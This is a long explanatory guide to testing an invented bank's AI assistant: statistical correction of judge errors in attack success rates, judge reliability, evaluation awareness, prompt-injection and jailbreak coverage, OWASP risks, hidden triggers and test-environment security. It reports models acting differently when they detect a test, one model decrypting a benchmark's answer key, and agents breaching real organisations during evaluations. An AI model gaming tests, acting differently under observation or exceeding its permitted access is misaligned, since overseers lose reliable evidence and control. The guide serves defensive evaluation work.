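Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent flags 3 per cent of the bank assistant's replies. The corrected failure rate is 0.01 / 0.83, or about 1.2 per cent. In 1,000 replies, the judge would flag about 10 of the 12 real failures and 20 of the 988 acceptable replies. Two thirds of the reported failures are therefore false alarms, although the judge is right about 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy is a poor guide because a judge that never flagged anything would be right almost 99 per cent of the time.

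Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the error changes direction as failures become more common. With this judge, the observed failure rate is too high when the true rate is below about 12 per cent and too low above that. A product that really fails half the time would have an observed rate of 43.5 per cent.

The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on estimates of sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled replies. If the specificity were 97 per cent instead of 98, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 99 per cent it would be 2.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the bank judged 2,000 test replies and estimated the judge's error rates from 200 harmful and 200 acceptable labelled replies, the interval would run from 0 to about 3.4 per cent.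 Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 acceptable replies, so judging another 10,000 test replies would barely narrow the interval.

When failures are rare, it is better for people to read every flagged reply. In the example, they would read 30 replies out of 1,000 and confirm about 10. Dividing 10 by the sensitivity of 0.85 allows for the failures the judge missed and again gives about 12. The bank still needs to estimate sensitivity, but it no longer depends on specificity, which it can't measure precisely enough.

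The correction can also make a comparison worse. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge no better than chance, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to biology exam questions. The denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores can therefore badly distort the comparison. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, this ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

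Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates can be reused on new data if its mistakes depend only on whether the reply is right or wrong. Fiedler's biology results violate that condition. The questions were not about safety, but a bank that changes its model supplier has the same problem, and should label some of the new model's replies before it uses the old error rates to correct the new results.

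### How reliable the judges are

Few published judges come close to 98 per cent specificity on difficult replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdicts of human labellers on 596 replies from HarmBench. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful replies, and 83.5 per cent of the replies it flagged were harmful. Gao's figures imply that it also flagged about 16 per cent of the harmless replies, which is a specificity of about 84 per cent. Its specificity would probably be higher in an ordinary test that includes more plain refusals, because they are easier to judge than many of these replies.

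Three general-purpose models acting as judges had the opposite weakness. They raised few false alarms but caught only 6, 17 and 65 per cent of the harmful replies. The same transcripts could therefore give a very low ASR or a fairly high one, depending on the judge. Adding just one refusal sentence before the harmful text reversed 39 to 88 per cent of these judges' correct verdicts. The judges were small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the results are a poor guide to how a large commercial judge would perform. They are still a good reason to try the refusal sentence on whichever judge the bank uses.

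Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. However, precision depends on how common harmful replies are. The bank's judge, with 85 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity, has a precision of 98 per cent when half of all replies are harmful and 34 per cent when 1.2 per cent are. Multiplying the bank's 3 per cent by a precision measured on a balanced set of examples would therefore hardly change it.

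Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher verdict in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels for replies that four open models gave under several kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, well-known automated judges did only slightly better than guessing. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged. This saved money, but it excluded the plain refusals that make up most of a real test and that judges usually classify correctly. The finding therefore shows that judges are bad at telling successful attacks from plausible false alarms, not that half of all verdicts in a typical test are wrong.

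False alarms distort results most when an attack makes many tries and stops at the first flagged reply. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tries is 87 per cent. A model that never failed would appear to fail on most goals. Schwinn and colleagues found this pattern in best-of-N attacks, which can make up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at one.

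Adding more judges helps less than it might seem. For some kinds of request, the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. *MT-JailBench* required three judges to agree, which removes errors that only one of them makes but leaves the errors they share.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition because they allowed some attacks more attempts than others.

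One study reported an attack success rate of 89 per cent for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31 per cent for the gradient attack GCG, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation changes the settings that control how the model draws its next token. For each request, it collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. GCG had one reply per request, after 500 steps of optimisation. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

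Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered harmful requests, trying each one 50 times at a high temperature. Of these requests, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent on the same model with about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little. A supplier who charges for a sophisticated attack should show that it succeeds more often than resending the unaltered request the same number of times.

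The prompts may also fail to test what the report claims. The earlier study's "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's rules forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the study's ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would score badly for doing little or nothing wrong.

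Using the same judge for both products doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In a numerical example from the paper, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, yet their expected ASRs are 46 and 60 per cent. They differ because the judge flags 76 per cent of the first system's real failures and 16 per cent of its acceptable replies, but 90 and 30 per cent of the second's. Real judges show such differences too. Two judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's harmless ways of responding as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

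The bank will most often compare this month's assistant with last month's. It should keep the prompts, the number of tries and the stopping rule the same. It should have people label a sample of replies from both versions, because if the new version starts its answers with an apology, a judge that reacts to apologies could report a false improvement. The bank should also repeat the whole test on the old version. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an ASR measured in one session may not recur in the next, so a change is convincing only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same version.

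### Models that recognise a test

Even with a perfect judge and a large sample, the results would mislead the bank if the model behaved differently under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could do this better than chance. The best scored 0.714 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The researchers also measured 140 effects of changing how HarmBench's harmful requests were framed. Only 21 were statistically significant, but the largest was a 30-percentage-point rise in compliance.

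A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a suspicion that the model is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports more refusals in runs where this happens. That doesn't prove that the suspicion caused the refusals, because a blatantly dangerous request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal.

Experiments that try to isolate the cause disagree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements of suspicion into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such suspicion raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), earlier work found a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. The size of the effect evidently depends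 on the model, so the bank can't apply a correction from somebody else's study.

Developers can also interfere with a model's internal workings. The thezvi blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic on an experiment that suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. Claude Opus 4.6 then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while most other results changed little. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may therefore be less safe in real use than its tests suggest. But it also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would be just as cautious with a real attacker.

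If the reassuring explanation is right, evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests with ordinary customers than for attack tests. A fraudster's message looks suspicious whether or not it is part of a test. A real customer's worried message about her rent does not look suspicious, but a simulated customer's message might if it is too tidy.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test will miss some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that training on information about evaluations can make a model behave more safely in them even if it never mentions a test. Measures can also conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic's system card for the model reports "concerning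 hints" of evaluation awareness with only modest effects on behaviour. A forum critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates the problem.

Recognising a test can also inflate a model's competence score. Claude Opus 4.6 took a web-search benchmark of 1,266 problems. On two of them, after ordinary searches failed, it identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. It tried this 16 more times without success.

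The bank can reduce the problem by testing through the normal interface, with realistic account data and messages modelled on real ones. It can also write each request twice, once in the style of a benchmark and once as a customer would type it, and compare the results. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might recognise both versions as tests, or neither.

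### What a report must state

A reader can use an ASR only if the report also gives these facts:

- **The product:** the model version, system prompt, tools, guardrails, temperature and reasoning setting, the date, and whether the test reached the whole product or only the model.
- **The attacks:** where the prompts came from, how the testers chose them, how many distinct goals they cover, and whether the attacker could adapt.
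- **The tries:** how many each goal received, whether each began a new conversation, when the attack stopped, and whether one success was enough to count the goal.
- **The judge:** the written definition of a failure, who or what applied it, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled replies from this product, with the number of labels.
- **The counts:** successes and attempts as whole numbers, the number of separate conversations, and an interval that allows for grouping and for the judge's errors.
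- **Signs of test recognition:** how the testers looked for them and what they found.

For the invented bank, a usable result might read: "We tried each of 300 goals concerning investment advice once, in a new conversation with the full product as configured on 3 March. The judge flagged nine replies, and two reviewers confirmed four of them as failures. The confirmed failure rate was 1.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 3.4 per cent, before allowing for failures the judge missed. The judge caught 85 of 100 replies that people had labelled as failures."

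## What each method covers and misses

The 300 attempts to get investment advice from the invented bank's assistant produced four confirmed failures. This result is evidence about investment advice only, not about the bank's search index or hour-long conversations with customers. A test's coverage is the part of a stated set of possible faults that the test could have detected. Testers can list such a set for some kinds of fault but not for others.

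### A list of endpoints and a sample of prompts

Suppose the bank's software has 40 endpoints and four roles: a visitor without a login, a customer, a support worker and an administrator. A penetration tester can test each of the 160 combinations. Her list may omit a forgotten endpoint, and she checks each combination only against the attacks she tries, but she can still say fairly precisely which parts of the software she did not reach.

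No such list exists for prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try, and each reply in a long conversation allows many different next messages. Testers therefore sort possible attacks into a taxonomy of categories and sample from each. *AutoPI* uses PIATLAS, a taxonomy of prompt injections with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Trying each sub-technique once on each of the bank's 200 goals would take 26,400 attempts. Even then, one refusal would not rule out an attack, because the next reply might differ. Lempinen and colleagues cite a study which found that most security-testing frameworks for language models nevertheless treat each run as an isolated event.

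Some researchers define "coverage" differently. *AutoPI* counts a technique as covered only if at least one attack using it succeeded. By that measure, a perfectly robust assistant would have zero coverage however thorough the test. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), which measures coverage over policy categories and languages, acknowledges that a higher value can mean either a better testing method or a less safe model. A buyer should ask for both the number of techniques tried and the number that worked.

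The attack success rate (ASR) does not measure how many distinct vulnerabilities a search finds or a defence removes. *AutoPI* cites a comparison of two searches from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. The search that kept exploiting what had worked had an ASR of 45.5 per cent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the one that kept exploring had an ASR of 40.0 per cent and found 81. Of three defences that ASPIRE tested, PIGuard lowered the ASR most but removed only 12.5 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities.

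Leaving out one class of attack can hide a product's worst weakness. In a Google test that *AutoPI* also cites, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios. When the attacker could use only "turn injection", which fakes the structure of the model's input, the model withstood it in 36 per cent. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique. The usual benchmarks for AI agents use only two to four of the six PIATLAS classes.

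A taxonomy can also be wrong for the product being tested. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats criticisms that developers' own teams prefer the developers' categories of harm to those users might name, and that popular taxonomies are too general for a particular setting. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that testers tend to concentrate on risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulation or publicly controversial. A false promise of a £60 refund is none of these, so the bank would have to add it to the taxonomy.

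Comparing the findings of two teams that worked separately can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so its 15 may be about half of all the failures, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the same difficult failures.

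### Twelve faults in the bank assistant

The table lists twelve invented faults and a judgement of whether each method would find them. The judgements are based on how the methods work, and nobody has tested them. They are also based on these assumptions about how each method is used. The penetration tester sends no hostile prompts. The red team attacks a full test copy of the product through the chat box and payment descriptions, and wipes the memory between attempts. The long-conversation tester simulates both hostile and ordinary customers.

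| Area | Fault | Penetration test | Algorithmic red teaming | Long-conversation testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A customer can open a stranger's conversation by changing its number | Probably | Could not | Could not | Someone has to alter the web request |
| Infrastructure | The key for looking up payments can also move money | Probably | Could not | Could not | Someone has to inspect the key's permissions |
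| Infrastructure | Under heavy load, the server sometimes sends a reply to the wrong customer | Might | Might | Might | It takes many simultaneous users and someone who notices the stray reply |
| Single prompt | The assistant recommends a share when asked to write a scene for a play | Could not | Probably | Might | Role play is a standard attack, and a hostile simulated customer may try it |
| Single prompt | The assistant recommends a share if the request is in Welsh | Could not | Might | Might | Only a test in Welsh would reveal it |
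| Single prompt | "I'm in a hurry" makes the assistant open a dispute without confirming the merchant's name | Might | Might | Might | The tester or judge has to know the rule |
| Injection | A payment description makes the assistant email transactions to a stranger | Might | Probably | Might | The red team plants such text, and a penetration tester may notice the unrestricted email tool |
| Injection | Hidden text in an uploaded letter makes the assistant call a scam payment genuine | Could not | Might | Might | Someone has to think of uploading such a letter |
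| Injection | A payment description alters the saved notes, and a statement goes to the wrong address weeks later | Might | Could not | Might | The red team wipes the notes, and a long test needs the planted text in its first session |
| Long dialogue | Small steps lead the assistant to write a text message impersonating the bank | Could not | Could not | Probably | Each red-team attempt starts a new conversation |
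| Long dialogue | After a customer declines help once, the assistant never offers it again | Could not | Could not | Probably | It appears only over linked sessions |
| Long dialogue | After 60 turns, the software cuts a customer's request for letters by post | Might | Could not | Might | The conversation has to last that long, unless a penetration tester notices how the software trims it |

Having the fewest entries marked "could not" is a poor reason to buy long-conversation testing alone. Most of its entries are "might", and a budget of 200 long conversations gives each of those faults few chances to appear. It also could not find a stranger reading conversations or a key that can move money, which are two of the most dangerous faults in the table.

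For half of the faults, no method is rated better than "might". These faults are usually missed because nobody thought to test in Welsh, upload a poisoned letter or write down the rule about merchants' names, and more attempts of the same kind would not help. Equipment also matters. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of testers at a physical bank, who need lockpicks to test the doors but would look suspicious carrying them while trying to talk their way past staff.

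To replace these guesses with measurements, the bank could put a dozen known faults into a test copy, give the copy to each team without telling them what to look for, and count how many each team finds. The results would apply only to faults like the planted ones, but they would be better evidence than a supplier's description of its method.

### The three methods and the OWASP Top 10

Many buyers use OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks, as a checklist. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), incident data now accounts for a quarter of the ranking and expert votes for most of the rest. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

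The categories below follow the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. The method given for each category is a judgement and not part of the OWASP ranking.

| 2026 rank and risk | Method to start with | A test for the bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Algorithmic red teaming | Put adaptive attacks in messages and payment descriptions |
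| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Penetration test | Request another customer's records directly |
| 3. Excessive agency | Penetration test | Send each tool the worst request a fooled model could write |
| 4. Supply chain | None of the three alone | Check the origin of models and other components |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | None of the three alone | Check who can change the training data and help pages |
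| 6. Unbounded consumption | Penetration test | Try to run up a large bill from one account |
| 7. Misinformation | Long-conversation testing | Check promises about fees and refunds against the bank's records |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Algorithmic red teaming | Try to extract the system prompt |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Penetration test | Search one customer's account for a phrase planted in another's |
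| 10. Improper output handling | Penetration test | Give the web page a fixed reply containing a harmless script |

Several risks need more than the listed method. Hidden context exposure covers system prompts, tool descriptions and other text not meant for users. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers can discover such text and to keep passwords out of it. Whether a tester can extract the system prompt therefore matters less than what it contains, which a reviewer can check by reading it. For unbounded consumption, Citadelo warns that limiting the number of requests is not enough, because one request can set off many expensive operations. The bank's tester should also try a very long conversation, since the software resends the transcript at every turn.

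The ranking doesn't reliably show how often each risk causes incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would fall outside the top ten if only incident counts mattered. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the risk were smaller than experts believe. A bank that tested only the top three risks would miss misinformation, which ranks seventh even though Infosecurity Magazine describes it as one of the leading threats by number of incidents.

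The categories are also broad enough to give false reassurance. OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any input, including a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A supplier could therefore claim to have tested the top risk after sending a few hundred jailbreaks through the chat box. Although a false promise of a refund counts as misinformation, none of the ten categories specifically covers a customer's distress or growing dependence on the assistant. The omission is reasonable because the list is for security teams. But a bank can test all ten risks and still know little about how the assistant affects its most vulnerable customers.

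### What the published papers cover

Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier review that several of them wrote at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In that review, all 99 papers on AI red teams recorded an attack on an AI component, and none of the 69 on cyber red teams did. The AI papers left out scanning, vulnerability analysis, conventional exploitation and any agreement with a client on scope and rules.

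Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers in that review concentrated on direct prompt attacks, while about 5 per cent examined retrieval databases and 1 per cent training data. Adversa AI is a security vendor with an interest in presenting current testing as incomplete, but its figures fit the pattern that Sinha and colleagues describe.

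A count of papers is weak evidence of what testers do at work. Researchers publish new techniques, and few journals would accept an account of a routine port scan. Commercial penetration tests are usually confidential. Academic researchers often reach a model only through its supplier's public interface, and may not have permission to scan the servers behind it. The finding that all 99 papers attacked an AI component is also close to true by definition, because reviewers choosing AI red-team papers would hardly have included one that didn't.

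Known cases also show that the fields are not strictly divided in practice. Microsoft's AI red team scanned a video application's services and exploited outdated software, and the researchers who broke into McDonald's hiring system had first tried prompt injection on its chatbot. The count is better evidence that researchers in each field have few published examples of combined work to learn from.

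### Time, skills, cost and useful life

Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts the price of AI red teaming at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack. Forrester is an analyst firm, and its article advertises a longer report on choosing suppliers, so these are rough market figures. Two complete runs of one automated attacker described earlier cost about $116 in model fees, so most of a $25,000 bill presumably covers the supplier's profit and the staff who connect the product, choose goals, check the judge and write the report.

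Human judging can take longer than the attacks. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* reports that judges at GRT 2, a red-teaming event, worked nonstop through the weekend to evaluate the submitted reports. Long conversations take even longer to judge. At ten minutes per 20-turn transcript, a reviewer would need about 33 hours to read 200 transcripts that a program could generate overnight. A penetration test has fewer findings to check, but a specialist first has to spend days exploring the software.

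The three methods require skills that hardly overlap. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists what a full test may require, including cloud security, identity management, model evaluation, human factors and knowledge of the field the system is used in. Few people have all of these. For the bank, a penetration tester needs the security skills, an algorithmic red team needs programming and statistics, and a long-conversation test needs someone like a debt adviser. Majumdar and colleagues note that most employees who red-team AI have limited knowledge of linguistic, cultural, legal or ethical matters. Repeatedly reading crisis conversations can distress testers, and Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting their exposure and offering recovery services.

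When the model changes, a finding about the search index remains useful, but attack success rates, stored prompts and conversation transcripts lose value. The customer profiles behind the long conversations keep their value because people in debt will still hide the worst facts until last, whichever model the bank uses. Well-researched profiles may therefore stay useful longer than anything else these tests produce.

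### Gaps shared by all three methods

None of these methods normally examines how the model was trained. Suppose the bank trains its assistant further on last year's chats, which include hundreds of messages from a fraudster praising a fake charity. The assistant may now recommend the charity, but a tester would have to ask about that charity to notice. Sinha and colleagues warn that particular pieces of data can cause failures that appear only much later in development. Auditing the training data is a better way to look for this problem. The bank would record where each file came from, search for clusters of near-identical text, and compare the assistant with a copy trained without the suspect chats.

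A hidden trigger is even harder to find by testing. Someone who tampers with a model can train it to behave normally until it receives a certain phrase. If the phrase is four random words from a list of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and a red team that makes 5,000 attempts has practically no chance of guessing it. The bank can check that its model file matches the supplier's original, but this helps only if the supplier's copy is clean. Researchers with access to the weights can look for signs of a trigger inside the model, but these methods are immature. Limiting the tools is therefore more dependable protection, as it is against prompt injection.

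Suppliers can change a model after testing ends. Majumdar and colleagues stress that testing before release can't anticipate every problem and that monitoring has to continue afterwards. The bank could have its contract require notice of model changes, and use a fixed version where the supplier offers one. It could also send the same 200 prompts every morning. If about two normally fail and one morning ten do, someone should investigate and probably repeat the larger tests.

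Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing remains limited to English. Translating the English prompts would help, but it would miss local scams, insults and ways of hinting at distress, and the judge may also be less accurate in the other language. Native speakers should write some of the tests and check the verdicts. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise of this kind on cultural bias, covering nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisers, say that it produced data for new benchmarks. A bank can run a smaller exercise with customers or staff who speak Welsh or Polish.

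Some harms are visible only across many users. Suppose the bank's assistant offers the hardship team to 62 per cent of struggling customers who write fluent English and 55 per cent of those who don't. A reviewer could read any one conversation without seeing anything unfair. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the bank would need about 770 customers in each group. Before release, it can look for the problem with pairs of simulated customers who have the same debts and ask the same questions but differ in how well they write. After release, it has to compare real outcomes, including how many people in each group reached the hardship team, because customers may respond differently even when the assistant makes the same offer.

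## How organisations combine the methods

The order in which the bank runs its tests affects how much work they take. If the bank removes the assistant's ability to email strangers after a design review, it doesn't have to spend a week measuring how often a merchant can trick the assistant into emailing one. The bank would have to repeat those measurements if it made them before the redesign.

### A working sequence

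The table gives a sequence of tests that would suit the invented bank. The triggers for each test matter more than the order, because most changes that make an old result useless happen between annual tests.

| Step | Trigger | Owner | Output | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | New product, tool, data source or group of users | Product manager, with security and debt-support staff | Ranked list of harms | No release while a serious harm has no planned test |
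| Architecture review | Finished design, or any new permission | Security architect | Diagram of data flows and the limits on each tool | Redesign if only the model guards an irreversible action |
| Penetration test | Launch, new endpoint or tool, and once a year | Security team, using outside testers | Reproducible faults with severities | Hold until a retest confirms the serious repairs |
| Automated hostile prompts | Every release, including edits to the system prompt | Engineering team | Confirmed failures, and the share of ordinary requests completed | Hold if a serious fault returns or failures exceed a limit set in advance |
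| Long-conversation tests | Launch, and any change to the model or memory | Debt-support team, with an engineer | Transcripts marked at the first departure from policy | Hold if the assistant mishandles a crisis or makes a false promise |
| Expert probing | Unexplained or borderline results from earlier steps | Outside specialists | New attacks, and explanations of old ones | Restrict the feature if no reliable fix exists |
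| Monitoring | Continuous from launch | Operations team | Alerts, reviewed logs and new test cases | Switch off a tool or restore the previous version |

A threat model lists the harms that matter, who could cause or suffer them, and how. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the harm and work backwards to the attacks. For each case they record the system, the actor and their methods, the weakness, and the impact. The actor may be an ordinary user, so the same form covers both a dishonest merchant and a care worker who can't pay her rent. They also consider what the model can do. A small model that can't decode Base64, for example, doesn't need testing with attacks encoded that way. The bank would have to revisit that decision whenever its supplier upgraded the model, because a more capable model may understand attacks the old one couldn't.

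What the architecture review has to cover depends on who runs the model. Schellman, which sells penetration tests, explains in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) that an established supplier secures its own servers, but the customer still has to protect its access keys, check how its pages display replies, and watch for a sudden large bill. A company that hosts a model itself must also control access to it, and one that has trained the model further should have testers examine the training data and the risk of leaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest assuming that a model given untrusted text may write anything, including any private information in its input. The reviewer can then ask what each tool in the architecture diagram would do if the model sent it the worst possible request.

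Schellman suggests testing AI features alongside a company's existing quarterly or annual penetration tests. This saves money, but a company that tests annually shouldn't wait until March to test a tool it added the previous April.

Automated runs are the easiest step to add to the release process. Red Hat, a software company, sells a platform that generates hostile prompts, attacks the model with garak and evaluates the guardrails in a single call. The bank would have to add its own rules and goals to any such platform. It should also treat a change of settings as a release, since in Cisco's study multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded twice as often with reasoning switched off.

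Organisations bring in experts late in the sequence because their time is expensive and earlier results show where to use it. A debt adviser, for example, could read the twelve conversations that two reviewers disagreed about instead of 200 chosen at random. Somebody who isn't responsible for the launch date should have the power to stop a release. A senior manager who overrules that person should record the reason and a date for reviewing the decision.

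### A year at the invented bank

Suppose the bank plans to launch in May. It expects its supplier to replace the model in July and wants to add a tool for changing contact details in October and a redesigned memory in November. The invented budget below assumes that a day of staff time costs £600 and a day of an outside specialist's time costs £1,200.

| Work | When | Staff days | Outside days | Cost (£) |
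|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and architecture reviews | January, October | 15 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Test copy of the product, and its security review | February | 50 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Penetration tests and retests | March, October | 0 | 25 | 30,000 |
| Automated runs, including £6,000 in model fees | From April | 60 | 0 | 42,000 |
| Three rounds of 200 long conversations, including £3,000 in model fees | April, July, November | 45 | 0 | 30,000 |
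| Expert probing | April, July | 0 | 15 | 18,000 |
| Monitoring | From May | 75 | 0 | 45,000 |
| Reserve for retests and unplanned changes | | | | 36,000 |
| **Total** | | **245** | **40** | **240,000** |

Model fees are less than 4 per cent of the total, and most of the rest is people's time. Each round of long conversations takes 15 staff days, because two reviewers each need about five days to read 200 transcripts and someone has to write the customer profiles. If none of the 200 conversations in a round went wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

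The July change of model requires a fresh automated search, another round of long conversations, and new human labels to check the judge, but no new penetration test if the software stays the same. October's contact-details tool creates a new route for stealing data, so it requires an architecture review and a seven-day penetration test before anyone sends hostile prompts to it. The redesigned memory in November mainly affects returning customers, so the third round should consist of linked sessions.

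A smaller firm with a tenth of the budget, £24,000, could keep a reduced version of most steps. Eight days of penetration testing would cost £9,600. The firm could then spend 22 staff days (£13,200) and £1,200 in model fees on the rest:

- two days on the threat model and design;
- six on setting up a free tool and about 50 stored prompts to run at every release;
- five on 30 long conversations, which customer-service staff would read;
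- nine on reviewing real conversations during the year.

The firm would have to give up expert probing and any precise estimate of failure rates. It would save most by building fewer features. An assistant that can look up an order but can't issue refunds, send email or remember earlier sessions has far fewer ways to cause harm, and the firm has less to test.

### The test environment needs its own security review

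The evaluation organisation METR reported that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Before the first run, whoever sets up a test therefore has to secure the test environment as carefully as the product.

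The bank's assistant is much less capable than those agents, but its test copy could still email real people or open real disputes. The reviewer should check that the copy holds only invented customers, that its keys work nowhere else, and that ordinary code blocks all outgoing traffic except to a short list of addresses. Someone should watch the first runs and be able to stop them at once. The attacking model and the judge need the same limits, because both read text that somebody wrote to manipulate a model.

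Testing can also create new weaknesses. To test the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, its developer built new software that connected a staging copy to a testing company's system. For a second set of tests, the team temporarily raised the limits on how many requests a sandbox copy would accept. Both steps were reasonable, and the case study, AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), reports no harm. But a connector left running after the test is an extra endpoint that nobody looks after. The bank's test plan should state who will remove the connector and any other temporary changes, and by what date.

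The bank should also get its supplier's written agreement before it sends thousands of hostile prompts. Sinha and colleagues point out that leading AI suppliers' usage policies often don't protect people who test in good faith. Without an agreement, the supplier may suspend the bank's account in the week of the launch.

### From a finding to a regression test

Suppose a simulated customer of the bank writes "I'm in a hurry", and the assistant opens a dispute without first confirming the merchant's name, which the bank's rules require. To reproduce the fault, the tester runs the same request in 20 new conversations with the memory wiped. The assistant skips the step in seven of them, according to the dispute system's records. It never skips the step in 20 more conversations without the phrase, so the phrase is the likely cause.

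She then rates the severity, considering how much damage the fault does, whether the bank can undo it, who can cause it and how often. A dispute against the wrong merchant is annoying but reversible, though any customer in a hurry could trigger one by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that when a harmless user and an attacker obtain the same harmful content, the harmless user's case is probably worse. The tester rates the fault as medium, to be fixed before the next release.

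The bank can choose between three kinds of fix. A software fix would make the dispute tool refuse any request unless the customer has pressed a button showing the merchant's name. A guardrail would use a second model to read the conversation and decide whether the customer had confirmed the name, though that model would sometimes be wrong. The bank could also change the original model's behaviour by strengthening the system prompt or asking the supplier for further training. The software fix is clearly best here because the rule is definite and ordinary code can enforce it.

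At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This lets testers move on to the next product, but a finding can get lost between teams. Sinha and colleagues divide the duties more explicitly. Testers must demonstrate the fault and argue fairly for its importance, and the organisation that owns the product must work with them on a repair. The bank's register of findings should therefore name one person to own each repair and one to retest it.

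This finding leads to two regression tests. One sends the dispute tool a request without the button press, which the tool must reject every time. The other repeats the hurried conversation 20 times at each release and checks that the assistant still helps the customer finish her dispute, because a repair that made disputes impossible would pass the first test.

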